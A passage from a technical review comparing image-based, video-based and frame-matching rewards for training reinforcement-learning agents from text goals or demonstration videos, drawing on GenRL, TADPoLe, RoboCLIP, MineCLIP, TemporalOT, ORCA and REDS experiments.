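Mazzaglia and colleagues train a world model on the recordings. An encoder compresses each image into a compact code, the latent state. A recurrent network takes in the latent states and actions in order and keeps a running summary of the past, which the model uses to predict the next latent state. A decoder turns latent states back into images. The researchers do not feed the summary to the encoder or decoder, so each latent state describes a single image and the summary holds the information about time.

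The connector, the network that turns InternVideo2 embeddings into sequences of these states, learns only from the agent's recordings. Once trained, it can also turn the embedding of an unfamiliar video, such as a drawing or a film of an animal, into a sequence of states for the agent's own body.

The aligner is the network that moves sentence embeddings closer to video embeddings. It would normally learn from captioned videos, but the agent's recordings have no captions. Mazzaglia and colleagues instead add random noise to video embeddings and train the aligner to recover the originals. If a sentence embedding is close enough to the matching video embedding, the aligner removes the difference between them as if it were noise.

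Removing the aligner lowered GenRL's average score over all its tasks from 0.76 to 0.17, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is an expert. Adding the same aligner to two methods with an ordinary cosine reward barely changed their scores (0.67 to 0.68 and 0.40 to 0.42), probably because a cosine reward only has to rank the agent's videos, while the connector needs an input like those it was trained on.

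While the agent practises inside the world model, the program passes the agent's state and the target through a layer of the decoder, then computes their cosine similarity. It also aligns the sequence of targets with the part of the imagined trajectory it fits best. For example, if a fallen figure has to run and the best fit begins at its twelfth state, the program compares the first twelve states with the first target, the thirteenth with the second, and so on. The figure can therefore earn reward for getting up without being penalized for starting to run late.

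Before training begins, a designer can also decode the targets into pictures to check how the system has interpreted a sentence. But in Minecraft the decoded pictures were blurry, and Mazzaglia and colleagues expect this to cause trouble with precise actions such as attacking a zombie.

### One learner, two encoders

Mazzaglia and colleagues compared GenRL with agents trained on ordinary similarity rewards. The image reward is the cosine similarity between the SigLIP-B embeddings of the sentence and the current frame. The video reward uses InternVideo2, a video-text encoder, and the latest 8 frames. All the agents learned offline, from a fixed set of recordings with 1.8 to 3.6 million images for each simulated body or scene.

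The experiments tested both rewards with four learners: IQL, TD3+BC, TD3 and WM-CLIP. IQL and TD3+BC stay close to the recorded actions, while TD3 is less conservative. WM-CLIP trains inside the same world model as GenRL, but it predicts the encoder's embedding from the model's state and then computes the usual cosine similarity. The table gives averages calculated from the results for 14 tasks whose behaviour appears in the recordings. Each cell gives the image score first and the video score second.

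| Learner | 3 standing tasks | 7 walking and running tasks | 4 kitchen tasks | All 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.32 / 0.33 | 0.11 / 0.03 | 0.31 / 0.29 |
| TD3+BC | 0.71 / 0.51 | 0.27 / 0.26 | 0.13 / 0.01 | 0.33 / 0.24 |
| TD3 | 0.55 / 0.57 | 0.14 / 0.39 | 0.17 / 0.33 | 0.23 / 0.41 |
| WM-CLIP | 0.90 / 0.74 | 0.20 / 0.67 | 0.03 / 0.71 | 0.30 / 0.70 |
| GenRL | video only: 0.90 | video only: 0.78 | video only: 0.76 | video only: 0.80 |

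With WM-CLIP, the pattern for the simulated bodies is close to what the theory predicts. The video score did better on every one of the seven walking and running tasks, which are motion goals, and it had no advantage on standing. (The image score's lead on standing comes almost entirely from one figure, the stickman, with 0.71 against 0.32.)

With the image score, WM-CLIP reached 1.01 for a standing two-legged walker and 0.97 for a standing quadruped, but only 0.21 and 0.47 when the same bodies had to walk. The video score raised the walking results to 0.91 and 0.92. Missing information about movement is a plausible reason for the drop with the image score, since the encoder, body and background were the same for standing and walking. The standing results make it hard to attribute the drop to an encoder that couldn't recognize the figures.

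This result does not contradict the controlled tests, in which InternVideo2 performed at chance on opposite actions, because the agent does not need to tell opposites apart here. Many of the recordings come from agents that were learning to run, so the reward mainly has to favour running over standing and stumbling. Mazzaglia and colleagues did encounter the weakness on another task, where they count both forward and backward flips as successes because the encoder "struggles to distinguish directions".

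The advantage of video also depends heavily on the learner. It was large with WM-CLIP, smaller with TD3, and absent with both conservative methods. One likely reason is that a learner that stays close to the recorded actions makes less use of the reward. Memory may also matter, because the video reward depends on 8 frames, while TD3 and the conservative methods receive only 3 stacked frames and so lack some of the information that determines their reward. WM-CLIP predicts its reward from the world model's summary of the past as well as the latest state, so it can take account of all 8.

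### The kitchen tasks

The largest gap in the table is in the kitchen, where WM-CLIP averaged 0.03 with the image score and 0.71 with the video score. Time should matter least there, because a single image is enough to judge any of the four goals: an open microwave, a light that is on, a red burner and a cabinet door that has slid open.

Something other than the limits of single-frame scores must therefore affect the results. SigLIP-B and InternVideo2 differ in size and training data as well as in the number of frames they use. Mazzaglia and colleagues tuned the wording of the prompts for InternVideo2, though they report that the tuned prompts mostly helped SigLIP too. Some prompts, such as "opening the microwave fully open", describe an action rather than a result, which may suit an encoder trained on videos of people doing things. Video might also help less directly, if a moving door is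 easier to recognize than a door that has changed position.

Replacing SigLIP with another image encoder changed the results on individual tasks a great deal. With LIV, an image-text encoder intended for robot control, WM-CLIP scored 0.67 on the cabinet task, where it had scored 0 with SigLIP. It scored 0 on the other three tasks, so its average was 0.17. Neither image encoder came close to InternVideo2 overall.

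GenRL shows a small drawback of using video for end-state goals. Its target sequences often move slightly even when the prompt describes something static. On the burner task, GenRL scored 0.62, while WM-CLIP scored 0.78 with the same video encoder. Mazzaglia and colleagues suggest cutting the target sequence to a single state for static prompts, but they preferred to use one method for all prompts.

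None of the 14 tasks requires several steps in a given order or forbids anything along the way. What the agents can do also depends on what the recordings contain. When Mazzaglia and colleagues asked for a cabinet to be opened that was probably never open in the data, the arm reached for it but did not open it.

### Diffusion models as scorers

A pretrained video model can also supply a reward without comparing embeddings. Luo, He and colleagues (2024), in *Text-Aware Diffusion for Policy Learning*, use diffusion models, which generate pictures or videos by starting from random noise and removing it step by step to fit a caption. To score an existing image, their method TADPoLe adds noise to it and asks the model to predict that noise twice, once with the goal sentence as a caption and once without. If ε₀ is the real noise and ε₁ and ε₂ are the predictions with and without the caption, the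 two parts of the reward are

a = ‖ε₁ − ε₂‖²

b = ‖ε₂ − ε₀‖² − ‖ε₁ − ε₀‖²

The first part measures how much the caption changes the prediction. The change should be larger if the noisy image contains something that fits the caption. The second part measures how much the caption improves the prediction, and Luo and colleagues intend it to favour natural-looking behaviour.

As an example with only two numbers per prediction, suppose the real noise is (0.6, 0.4), the prediction with the caption is (0.5, 0.5) and the prediction without it is (0.2, 0.1). Then a = 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25 and b = 0.25 − 0.02 = 0.23. The method multiplies a by 2,000 and b by 200, compresses each with a logarithm, and adds them:

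r = ln(1 + 500) + ln(1 + 46) ≈ 6.2 + 3.9 = 10.1

(For negative values, the method compresses the size in the same way and keeps the sign.)

Luo and colleagues acknowledge that an agent cannot learn speed, or in some cases direction, from a model that scores images separately. Video-TADPoLe therefore adds noise to a window of consecutive frames and scores them together with a text-to-video model. The reward for a step is averaged over every window that contains the resulting frame, so it depends on both earlier and later frames.

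For comparison, they trained agents using the cosine similarity between ViCLIP's embeddings of the sentence and of 8 frames as the reward. All the agents used the same learning algorithm. The table gives the true reward for walking, summed over episodes of 300 steps.

| Training reward | Input to the reward | Humanoid | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true reward itself | Simulator state | 275.1 | 280.1 |
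| Video-TADPoLe | Best window of 1, 2, 4 or 8 frames | 145.6 | 60.2 |
| ViCLIP | 8 frames | 25.5 | 14.7 |
| LIV | 1 frame | 0.7 | 16.9 |
| Text2Reward | Simulator state | 3.4 | 63.2 |

The dog trained with ViCLIP learned to take up a pose and stay in it. ViCLIP's network mixes information across frames, so it could in principle score a walking dog higher than a still one. The same learner walked well when trained with the true reward, so it was not the obstacle. Most likely, the pose already scored well and the first clumsy steps did not score noticeably better.

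The humanoid trained with ViCLIP took steps, but sideways and with a lopsided body. Most of the 25 people in a paid study still accepted its video as "a person walking". Its true reward averaged 25.5 across five training runs, with a standard deviation of 40.5, which suggests that it learned very little in most runs.

The dog did no better with rewards from ViCLIP than with rewards from LIV, which scores one frame at a time. This is weak evidence about whether scoring frames together helps, because the two encoders were trained on different data. ViCLIP was also built from ViT-L-14, and a CLIP model of that size failed to teach kneeling in Rocamonde and colleagues' experiments. The text-to-video model, with about 1.5 billion parameters, is similar in size to the largest CLIP model.

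Some of Video-TADPoLe's lead probably comes from tuning. Luo and colleagues chose the two multipliers based on how well the humanoid stood and walked, and they report the best window for each task, while ViCLIP always received 8 frames. Removing the logarithm cut the humanoid's walking reward from 226.3 to 4.6, so the scale of a reward can matter as much as its content. The 226.3 is an average over three training runs, compared with 145.6 over five runs in the main experiment, which gives an idea of how much chance affects the results.

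The search over window lengths comes closer to isolating the effect of time, since the same model scores 1, 2, 4 or 8 frames. The best dog agent was trained with a 4-frame window. Even though the goal was a motion, agents trained with 8 or more frames consistently did worse. They learned a coherent movement and repeated it, but their poses fitted the sentence less well.

Images may not be necessary at all. Text2Reward uses a language model, here GPT-3.5, to write a reward program with access to speeds and joint positions. On the dog, it scored about as well as Video-TADPoLe, though Luo and colleagues found the Video-TADPoLe dog more natural because it appeared to take steps.

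They also retested the largest CLIP model as a single-frame reward. The humanoid stood almost as well as with the true reward (247.1 against 287.7), and most participants accepted its lotus position and splits. But they rejected its kneeling, which had a 100% success rate in Rocamonde and colleagues' experiments with a different simulator, learning algorithm, goal sentence and judges.

Results can differ greatly even between two image scores. On ten tasks for a simulated robot arm, agents trained with the CLIP reward succeeded in 25.0% of tests on average, while agents trained with the single-image version of TADPoLe succeeded in 50.6%. A gap of that size between an image score and a video score would therefore not prove that the extra frames caused it.

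### RoboCLIP and the last frame

Sontakke and colleagues tested text goals on three tasks from Meta-World, the same collection of robot-arm tasks that Luo and colleagues used. The arm had to close a drawer, close a door or press a button. S3D scored each episode once, at the end.

They first checked whether S3D could interpret the simulated scenes. For each task, they recorded ten videos of varying quality and calculated how well S3D's scores for each sentence agreed with the true reward. Agreement was highest for the sentence that described the task. But the sentences name different objects ("green drawer", "black box", "red button"), so an encoder could pass this check just by recognizing objects.

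Agents trained only on the S3D score earned more than twice as much true reward as agents trained with GAIL and AIRL, two methods that learn a reward from demonstrations. Both methods usually need many demonstrations but had only one here. On harder tasks, such as pushing a coffee cup or opening a faucet, the arm sometimes approached the object without finishing the task.

To test whether video was necessary, Sontakke and colleagues replaced S3D with CLIP and scored only the last image of each episode. The resulting agents did very poorly. The researchers suggest that CLIP recognizes the objects in a frame but has no information about "the dynamics of motion and task completion".

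The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. CLIP was trained on captioned pictures, while S3D was trained on instructional videos full of hands moving objects, so replacing S3D with CLIP changed the training data and the network as well as the number of frames. RoboCLIP's text tasks are also end-state goals, so a last frame that shows a closed drawer is enough to judge success. If CLIP fails to reward that frame, the cause is more likely to be how it processes the simulated scene than the absence of earlier frames.

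Luo and colleagues' results on the same three tasks point in that direction. With the largest CLIP model scoring every frame, their agents closed the drawer in 100% of tests, closed the door in 79.7%, and pressed the button in 30.0%. These agents also received a signal when they succeeded, which may explain much of their success on the easier tasks. Still, the results suggest that an image score can be useful for tasks like these.

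Another problem is how the policy was chosen. Sontakke and colleagues trained for a fixed number of steps and then picked the best saved policy by the true task reward, which they acknowledge would not be available in a real application. Suppose an agent's success varies during training and only one of twenty saved policies closes the drawer. Picking by true reward would find that policy, but a designer with only the similarity score might not. Rocamonde and colleagues chose their policies by CLIP reward, and Luo and colleagues used the last policy, so their results are closer to what a designer could expect in practice.

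### Attention against averaging in MineCLIP

*MineDojo* comes closest to isolating the effect of time. It compares two versions of MineCLIP that receive the same 16 frames, start from the same image encoder and train on the same Minecraft videos. One averages the frame embeddings, which discards their order, while the other combines them with a small transformer. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three training runs.

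| Task | Attention | Averaging | Hand-written reward | Success signal only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk a cow | 64.5 | 6.5 | 62.8 | 0.0 |
| Hunt a cow | 83.5 | 0.0 | 48.3 | 0.3 |
| Shear a sheep | 12.1 | 0.6 | 52.3 | 0.0 |
| Hunt a sheep | 8.1 | 0.0 | 41.9 | 0.3 |
| Fight a spider | 80.5 | 60.1 | 87.5 | 47.8 |
| Fight a zombie | 47.3 | 72.3 | 49.8 | 8.8 |
| Fight a pigman | 1.6 | 0.0 | 13.6 | 0.0 |
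| Fight an enderman | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Find a nether portal | 37.4 | 89.8 | – | – |
| Find an ocean | 33.4 | 54.3 | – | – |
| Dig a hole | 91.6 | 88.1 | – | – |
| Lay a carpet | 97.6 | 98.8 | – | – |

The attention version did much better than the averaging version on the animal tasks, with a mean of 42% against 2%. The two were about equal in combat, with 32% and 33%, and the averaging version was ahead on the last four tasks, with 83% against 65%. *MineDojo* describes the attention version as the better reward in general, but it was better only on the animal tasks.

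The split is partly as expected. An ocean or a carpet is visible in any single frame, so the order of frames adds little, whereas chasing a cow involves movement. But fighting a zombie also involves movement, and the averaging version did better there.

Large differences between training runs make the table harder to interpret. The attention agents' success rate at finding portals had a standard deviation of 40.8 percentage points, which was larger than their mean success rate. The result for hunting cows is more reliable, because the attention agents reached 83.5% with a standard deviation of 7.1 points and the averaging agents never succeeded.

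For the eight animal and combat tasks, all MineCLIP agents also received a signal when they succeeded. Agents trained on that signal alone succeeded against spiders 47.8% of the time, so MineCLIP may have contributed little to the 60.1% success rate with averaging. For the last four tasks, the attention version's scores determined which episodes counted as successes. This could have favoured agents trained on the attention score, yet the agents trained on averages still did better. Both versions' scores closely matched human judgements of finished episodes of these tasks.

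Even on the animal tasks, attention's advantage over averaging does not necessarily come from using the order of the frames. The transformer can also give more weight to informative frames wherever they occur in the clip, such as the few where the cow is close, whereas an average weights all frames equally.

Other choices changed the results just as much. For milking a cow, leaving out the chance-level correction hurt results nearly as much as replacing attention with averaging. In another experiment, a single agent learned all twelve tasks by imitating successful episodes from MineCLIP-trained agents. It sheared sheep successfully 73.5% of the time, compared with 12.1% in the table.

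Training on footage of the game made a more consistent difference than how the model handled time. With an unmodified CLIP model, the success rate was zero on the animal and combat tasks, 26.3% on the portal task and 9.9% on the ocean task. *MineDojo* suggests that CLIP failed on the animal tasks because Minecraft's animals look too different from real ones. MineCLIP was trained on Minecraft videos, and even its averaging version did far better than CLIP on most of the combat and search tasks.

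The choice of Minecraft videos used to train the encoder also affects the reward. *Reinforcement Learning Friendly Vision-Language Model for Minecraft* (2023) retrained MineCLIP on a different collection of YouTube clips and obtained a more effective reward on eight tasks. With the official MineCLIP, an agent that had to hunt a chicken tended to stare at the sky, apparently because the sky scored highly. Although the score covered 16 frames, it could still reward a nearly motionless view.

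Later comparisons with MineCLIP do not always use the reward from *MineDojo*. In 2026, Chen and colleagues implemented the attention version as a baseline for their method, which compares single images. Their program uses the network's raw output for "match" as the reward and gives no reward until the 16-frame window is full. It omits the chance-level correction that made a large difference for cow-milking, so a weak baseline result could come from the way the output is converted into a reward and not from the video encoder.

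### Separating frames from encoders

A cleaner experiment would use the same video encoder and prompts throughout and change only the encoder's input. One group of agents would train on real windows of frames, a second on the latest frame repeated to fill the window, and a third on the same windows in shuffled order. Comparing the first group with the second would measure how much the extra frames help, and comparing it with the third would measure how much their order matters.

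Repeated and shuffled frames are unusual inputs, so an encoder could score them badly because its training data contained no such videos. Training the learner on shuffled windows also makes the reward noisier if each shuffle is different, which a fixed rearrangement would avoid. The test would be most informative on a task like pressing red and then green, where success always depends on order. Walking is a weaker test because even a shuffled window shows that the legs have moved.

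## Training experiments with a demonstration video: whole-clip, frame-by-frame and ordered matching

A sentence describing a task usually leaves out how to do it. A demonstration video shows every step, in order and at a particular speed, but a reward computed from the video may lose any of this information. How much it keeps depends on what the encoder puts into the single vector for each clip if the reward compares whole clips, or on the rule for matching frames of the agent's episode to frames of the demonstration if it compares frames.

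### One robot video as the goal

Sontakke and colleagues used demonstrations in Franka Kitchen, a simulated kitchen whose images did not match S3D's text embeddings well. When the goal is a video of the same kitchen, the encoder does not have to match simulated images to words. The robot arm's tasks were to move a kettle, open a sliding cabinet and open a hinged cabinet. For each task, RoboCLIP compared every finished episode with one video of a robot doing the task.

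The true reward, used only for evaluation, rose as the object got closer to its goal position; moving the hand alone did not raise it. RoboCLIP's agents learned all three tasks. Agents trained with GAIL and AIRL on one demonstration generally never interacted with the object, although those methods received the simulator's exact state.

A demonstration also helped in Meta-World. In recordings on the project page of Sontakke and colleagues, the arm trained on a sentence moved towards the door without closing it, while the arm trained on a robot video closed it. In the drawer task, both arms closed the drawer. These are single recordings, so they don't show how often each arm succeeded.

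### Copying the manner as well as the result

The trained arms also copied the style of the demonstrations. In the sliding-cabinet video, the arm makes a wide circular swipe, and the trained arm made a similar one, missed the cabinet, and readjusted to reach the handle. In the hinged-cabinet video, the arm twirls its wrist, and the trained arm did the same, missed the handle, and opened the door by pushing near the hinge.

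The final image does not show whether the twirl happened, so a reward based only on that frame could not have taught it. S3D's embedding must therefore carry some information from the middle of the video, and Sontakke and colleagues take the copying of the twirl as a sign that the embedding encodes motion.

This result is weaker evidence that the embedding encodes order. An average of frame embeddings would also score an episode higher if the arm passed through the same poses as in the demonstration, in any order. Training a second agent on the reversed video would help distinguish these explanations. If the arm then swiped in the opposite direction, the embedding would have to contain more than a set of poses.

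The manner of movement is the goal in a dance or a greeting, but in the cabinet task it interferes, because the twirl does nothing useful and the arm missed the handle while twirling. With only one video, the reward cannot separate what the demonstrator intended from what merely happened, and the dot product rewards matching either.

Sontakke and colleagues also edited the goal. They took the embedding of a video of a robot pressing a button, subtracted the text embedding of "red button", and added the text embedding of "green drawer". An agent trained on the edited embedding earned more true reward at closing the drawer than one trained on text alone, so the button video contributed something useful. But nearly any push against an open drawer closes it, so this is an easy test of whether the edited embedding still captures the pushing movement.

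### Human and animated demonstrations

Sontakke and colleagues tested whether the demonstrator had to be a robot. They used an animation of a hand pressing a red button, another of a hand opening a green drawer, and a phone video of a person opening a fridge. The robot had to do the corresponding Meta-World tasks, and it earned two to three times the true reward of agents trained with GAIL or AIRL on one robot demonstration.

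However, the arm did not finish the tasks. Recordings from Sontakke and colleagues show it moving close to the button but missing it, and grasping the drawer and the door without fully opening either. The score was good enough to lead the arm to the right object, though the matching colours may have helped, since the Meta-World button is also red and the drawer green. The arm completed the tasks after further training on one robot demonstration, this time with its recorded actions.

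### Why several demonstrations did worse than one

Adding demonstrations of the same task made RoboCLIP's reward worse. Sontakke and colleagues suggest that the dot product blends the demonstrations into a vector that may not correspond to any successful video.

Suppose two demonstrations have the embeddings (4, 0) and (0, 4), perhaps because one approaches a handle from the left and the other from the right. An episode that copies the first exactly has dot products of 16 and 0 with them, so its reward, the average, is 8. An episode with the embedding (2.83, 2.83), a vector of the same length, has a reward of 11.3. The agent therefore gets a higher reward for an approach between the two than for copying either one, even if the middle path runs into the door.

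Scoring each episode only against its best-matching demonstration avoids this, since the exact copy would earn 16 and the mixture 11.3. *Robot Policy Learning with Temporal Optimal Transport Reward* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses this rule with frame matching, and its agents improved with more demonstrations. Averaging the demonstrations is probably more of a problem than having many of them.

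### Rules for matching frames

Frame matching needs only an image encoder. Let o₁, …, o_T be the agent's images and d₁, …, d_m the demonstration's. The cost c(oᵢ, dⱼ) of matching two images is usually 1 minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings.

The simplest rule compares the first image of one video with the first image of the other, the second with the second, and so on. If the lengths differ, the program can stretch the shorter video. *Wan-R1* (2026) scores generated videos of robot movement against a recorded one. It stretches the shorter sequence of embeddings and averages the cosine similarities, with separate terms for order and for the endpoint. Stretching corrects a constant difference in speed but not a pause. RoboCLIP's sampling has the same effect because it reduces both videos to 32 frames.

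Optimal transport instead looks for the cheapest overall matching. Each agent image carries a weight of 1/T and each demonstration image can receive 1/m. A plan μ(i, j) specifies how much weight goes from agent image i to demonstration image j, and the program finds the plan μ* that minimizes

Σ c(oᵢ, dⱼ) μ(i, j)

The reward at step i is then

rᵢ = −Σⱼ c(oᵢ, dⱼ) μ*(i, j)

The cost depends on what the images show but not on when they occur. The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares this to checking that two trajectories have similar ingredients without checking their order. The reward for an image still depends on the rest of the episode, because later images can change how it is matched. Fu and colleagues point out that the same action in the same state can therefore earn different rewards in different episodes, which may make learning less stable.

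Dynamic time warping also requires matches to follow the order of both videos. *A Robust Task-Level Control Architecture for Learned Dynamical Systems* (2025) defines it as the path through pairs of images (i, j) with the smallest total distance. The path starts at the first pair, ends at the last, and at each step moves forward by one image in either video or in both, so no image is left out, but one image can match many. This is more flexible than GenRL's alignment, which shifts a target sequence to a later start without stretching it. *Data-driven simulator of multi-animal behavior with unknown dynamics* (2025) puts a warping distance directly into the reward for simulated animals.

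Ordered coverage asks whether the agent has matched all the demonstration's images in order. Huey, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video*, call their version ORCA. It first turns each cost into a number between 0 and 1 that stands for the probability that the agent is at subgoal j at time t:

P(t, j) = exp(−λ c(oₜ, dⱼ))

where λ sets how severely the method treats a mismatch. The coverage of the first j images by time t is

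C(t, j) = max{C(t−1, j), C(t, j−1) P(t, j)}

The agent either keeps the coverage it already had or improves it by matching image j now, after covering the earlier ones. For the first image, coverage is the best match so far. The reward is C(t, m−1) P(t, m), so a high reward requires the agent to have covered all the earlier images and to match the last one now. The reward falls if the agent leaves the final state.

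Time warping has to match every image in both videos, while ordered coverage has to match only those in the demonstration. Under ordered coverage, extra images in the agent's episode use up time but carry no other penalty.

### A demonstration performed backwards

Suppose a three-frame demonstration shows a robot pressing a red button, then a green one, then a blue one. The cost of matching two images is 0 if they show the same button and 1 if they don't, and λ = 1. The table gives the total cost for the first three rules, counted in mismatched pairs, and the total reward for ordered coverage.

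| Agent's three frames | Step-by-step cost | Transport cost | Warping cost | Ordered-coverage reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, green, blue | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.50 |
| Blue, green, red | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.41 |
| Red, red, green (slow) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.64 |
| Red, blue, blue (skips green) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.87 |

Plain optimal transport gives the backwards episode a perfect score, because it can match the agent's first image with the demonstration's last. The other rules penalize it. With ordered coverage, the correct episode earns 0.14, 0.37 and 1 at its three steps, while the backwards one earns 0.14 at every step.

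Step-by-step matching scores the slow agent as low as the backwards one, although the slow agent was doing the right thing and only ran out of time. Ordered coverage gives them different scores, but it ranks the agent that skipped green above the slow one, because being at the blue button earns partial credit even when an earlier step is missing. Raising λ to 5 lowers the score for a mismatch from 0.37 to 0.007, which makes that credit tiny but also leaves the agent with almost no reward until it has nearly finished.

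The weakness of time warping appears in longer episodes. Suppose the arm has pressed green, and moving to blue takes three frames that look like none of the demonstration's images. Those frames add 3 to the total distance. Staying at green until the end adds only 1, because the waiting frames match green exactly and only the last one has to be paired with blue. An agent that minimizes this distance never presses blue. Huey and colleagues give a similar counterexample in a grid world, and when they trained a robot arm to pull a lever, they also saw agents get stuck at an intermediate subgoal.

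### Transport with a time window

TemporalOT, a method by Fu and colleagues, adds order to optimal transport in two ways. First, it matches only images that are at most k steps apart in the two videos. In the button example, setting k to 1 raises the cost of the backwards episode from 0 to 2. Second, it compares short runs of images by averaging the cost over three consecutive pairs. This averaging alone makes the comparison partly sensitive to direction, because "green, then blue" is a poor match for "blue, then green" even though the images are the same.

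They tested it on nine Meta-World tasks with two demonstrations per task. The goal position changed from episode to episode, and an episode counted as a success only if the task was complete at the last step. The embeddings came from ResNet50, which was trained to classify photographs and has no text encoder or video input. The table gives average success rates over five training runs.

| Training signal | Average success (%) |
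|---|---|
| Success signal only | 20.8 |
| Imitating the recorded actions | 2.5 |
| Plain transport, γ = 0.99 | 27.8 |
| Plain transport, γ = 0.9 | 35.5 |
| Plain transport with an adjusted discount factor (ADS) | 35.9 |
| TemporalOT, γ = 0.9 | 61.1 |

The fairest comparison is between the two transport results with γ = 0.9, which differ by 26 points. The gap was largest on the task of pushing a bottle with a stick, where TemporalOT succeeded in 97.6% of tests and plain transport in 48.8%. Removing either the window or the three-image comparison made results worse. The window mattered more for opening a door, and the three-image comparison for pushing with the stick. Averaging over several images also reduces noise, so some of the gain may be unrelated to order.

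TemporalOT assumes that the agent and the demonstrator move at about the same speed. When Fu and colleagues kept only every second, third or fourth image of a basketball demonstration, success fell from 94.4% to 91.8%, 77.2% and 43.8%, respectively. They attribute the drop partly to lost information, since a faster demonstration has fewer images and may omit an important moment.

Many of the failures look like RoboCLIP's copied swipes. In one task, the arm had to put a brown block into a hole. It copied the demonstrated movement and ended in the right place, but without the block. The block was nearly the same colour as the table, so leaving it behind hardly changed the embedding. In other failed episodes, the arm made the right general movement without grasping a stick or a door handle.

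### Demonstrations that pause or speed up

Huey and colleagues tested what happens when the demonstration's speed changes partway through. They used one demonstration for each of ten Meta-World tasks, kept the first fifth at its original speed, and made the rest five to ten times faster.

This is a severe test for transport. If the original has 100 images, the altered version has 20 from the first fifth and 8 to 16 from the rest, so the first fifth makes up 56% to 71% of the demonstration. Because transport gives every image an equal share of the agent's time, the agent must spend more than half the episode on the first fifth of the original task to match the demonstration. A fixed time window does not change those shares.

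They also trained a simulated humanoid to raise or lower its arms while standing, using ten-image demonstrations they made by interpolating between two poses. The Meta-World scores below are the number of successful time steps divided by the demonstrator's number. The humanoid scores are the number of successful time steps out of 120.

| Reward | Meta-World, original speed | Meta-World, altered speed | Humanoid |
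|---|---|---|---|
| RoboCLIP | 0.05 | Failed on all tasks | 11.9 |
| Subgoal counter with a threshold | 0.26 | 0.16 | 10.4 |
| Time warping | 0.21 | 0.01 | 5.1 |
| Plain transport | 0.47 | 0.04 | 14.7 |
| TemporalOT | 0.43 | 0.11 | 6.6 |
| Ordered coverage only | 0.33 | 0.49 | 62.7 |
| TemporalOT, then ordered coverage | 0.57 | 0.50 | 43.3 |

At altered speed, both versions with ordered coverage did far better than the rest. At the original speed, ordered coverage on its own did worse than plain transport. Huey and colleagues attribute this to agents that settle for partial credit, like the agent that skips the green button. In the stick task, the arm went to the bottle without picking up the stick. Training with TemporalOT for the first half of the steps helped because it taught the arm to spend time on every stage. It did not help the humanoid, which learned almost nothing from TemporalOT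 and so lost half its training time.

The partial credit follows from the formula for coverage, which is e raised to minus λ times the total cost of the best ordered match. Huey and colleagues used λ = 1. If an image with the stick in the hand and one without it differ by a cost of only 0.05, missing the grasp entirely multiplies the reward by e^(−0.05) ≈ 0.95. Moving the rest of the arm a little closer to the demonstrated poses can make up for that loss.

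Huey and colleagues' result for plain transport at the original speed seems to conflict with that of Fu and colleagues, who found plain transport much worse than TemporalOT. But Huey and colleagues used the three-image comparison for all the frame-matching methods in Meta-World, so their "plain" transport was already somewhat sensitive to direction. The two experiments also used different measures of success and different numbers of demonstrations. Together, they suggest that the time window adds little once the cost takes neighbouring images into account, at least on these tasks.

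RoboCLIP averaged 0.47 on closing a door, with large differences between runs, and scored zero on the other nine tasks, which gives its overall score of 0.05. This is poor evidence against video encoders in general, because RoboCLIP gave one reward per episode while the frame-matching methods gave one at every step, and in Meta-World it also trained with a different learning algorithm. Huey and colleagues also evaluated the final policy of each run, whereas Sontakke and colleagues picked the best saved policy by its true reward. A fairer test would give the frame-matching rewards only as a sum at the end of the episode, or apply S3D to a sliding window.

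The subgoal counter works much like a reward machine with image labels. It advances to the next demonstration image when the current one scores above a fixed threshold. It enforces order strictly, yet it did much worse than ordered coverage at either speed, probably because it is hard to choose one threshold for a whole demonstration when some images are much easier to match than others. *TeViR* (2025) rewards progress similarly, by recording the farthest image the agent has matched in a generated sequence. Unless the program also checks that the agent matched the earlier images, the agent could gain credit by skipping ahead.

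### Demonstrations divided into labelled subtasks

The methods so far treat every image of the demonstration as equally important. In *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations*, Kim, Heo and colleagues (2025) instead label each image with the subtask in progress, such as reaching for a door handle or pulling the door. Their method, REDS, trains a reward model on these labels.

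A frozen CLIP network encodes the recent images, and a small transformer combines them. The reward model simultaneously learns to give rewards that correlate with the number of the current subtask, to score later images of a demonstration above earlier ones, and to place each stretch of video close to the text for its subtask. During practice, the program picks the subtask whose text is closest to the recent images and computes the reward for that subtask, so it doesn't need to be told which stage the agent has reached.

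Demonstrations don't show what failure looks like, so Kim and colleagues let an agent practise with the first version of the reward model and added its attempts to the training data. If an attempt stops resembling its current subtask closely enough, the program marks that subtask as failed and gives all the remaining images the same label. This trains the model not to give credit for a later stage just because the scene begins to look like it. The final model still receives only recent images, so it cannot check whether an earlier step happened if that step left no visible trace.

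On eight Meta-World tasks, with 50 demonstrations for the initial training, REDS trained agents more efficiently than the other learned rewards. It also did better than the hand-written reward on some tasks, including opening a drawer and pushing an object. In a harder test, a real robot had to pick up a furniture leg, insert it into a hole and screw it in. Kim and colleagues trained the reward model on 300 labelled demonstrations and 200 attempts by a partly trained policy. The robot then practised for 150 episodes.

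| Reward | Subtasks completed before practice | After practice |
|---|---|---|
| VIPER, which scores how predictable a video is | 1.10 | 1.25 |
| DrS, with a person identifying the current subtask | 1.05 | 1.10 |
| REDS | 1.10 | 2.45 |

Each figure is an average over only 20 attempts, but the gain from REDS is large, and DrS had more human help during practice. Kim and colleagues also compare the 2.45 with 1.8 for a policy trained on 500 demonstrations, which is a less fair comparison because that policy had no online practice.

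The reward model's scores closely followed the subtask labels on new furniture videos, with an EPIC distance of 0.071, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.99. On four Meta-World tasks, its distance from the hand-written rewards was 0.47 to 0.54, a correlation of about 0.42 to 0.56, so a reward can evidently be useful without reproducing the hand-written one. The other learned rewards were even further from the hand-written rewards.

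Replacing the transformer with a plain concatenation of the image embeddings made training much worse on two tasks. The concatenated embeddings still contain the images in order, so this result shows that the transformer used information about time better. It does not establish Kim and colleagues' conclusion that this information is essential.

### When frame matching can replace a video encoder

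If a robot demonstration from the same camera is available, matching its frames is probably better than comparing whole clips with a pretrained video encoder. Frame matching needs only an ordinary image network, gives the agent a reward at every step, and enforces order through the matching rule rather than relying on what the encoder learned about time. Ordered coverage suits demonstrations with pauses or changes of speed. TemporalOT is simpler and works well when the agent and the demonstration move at similar speeds.

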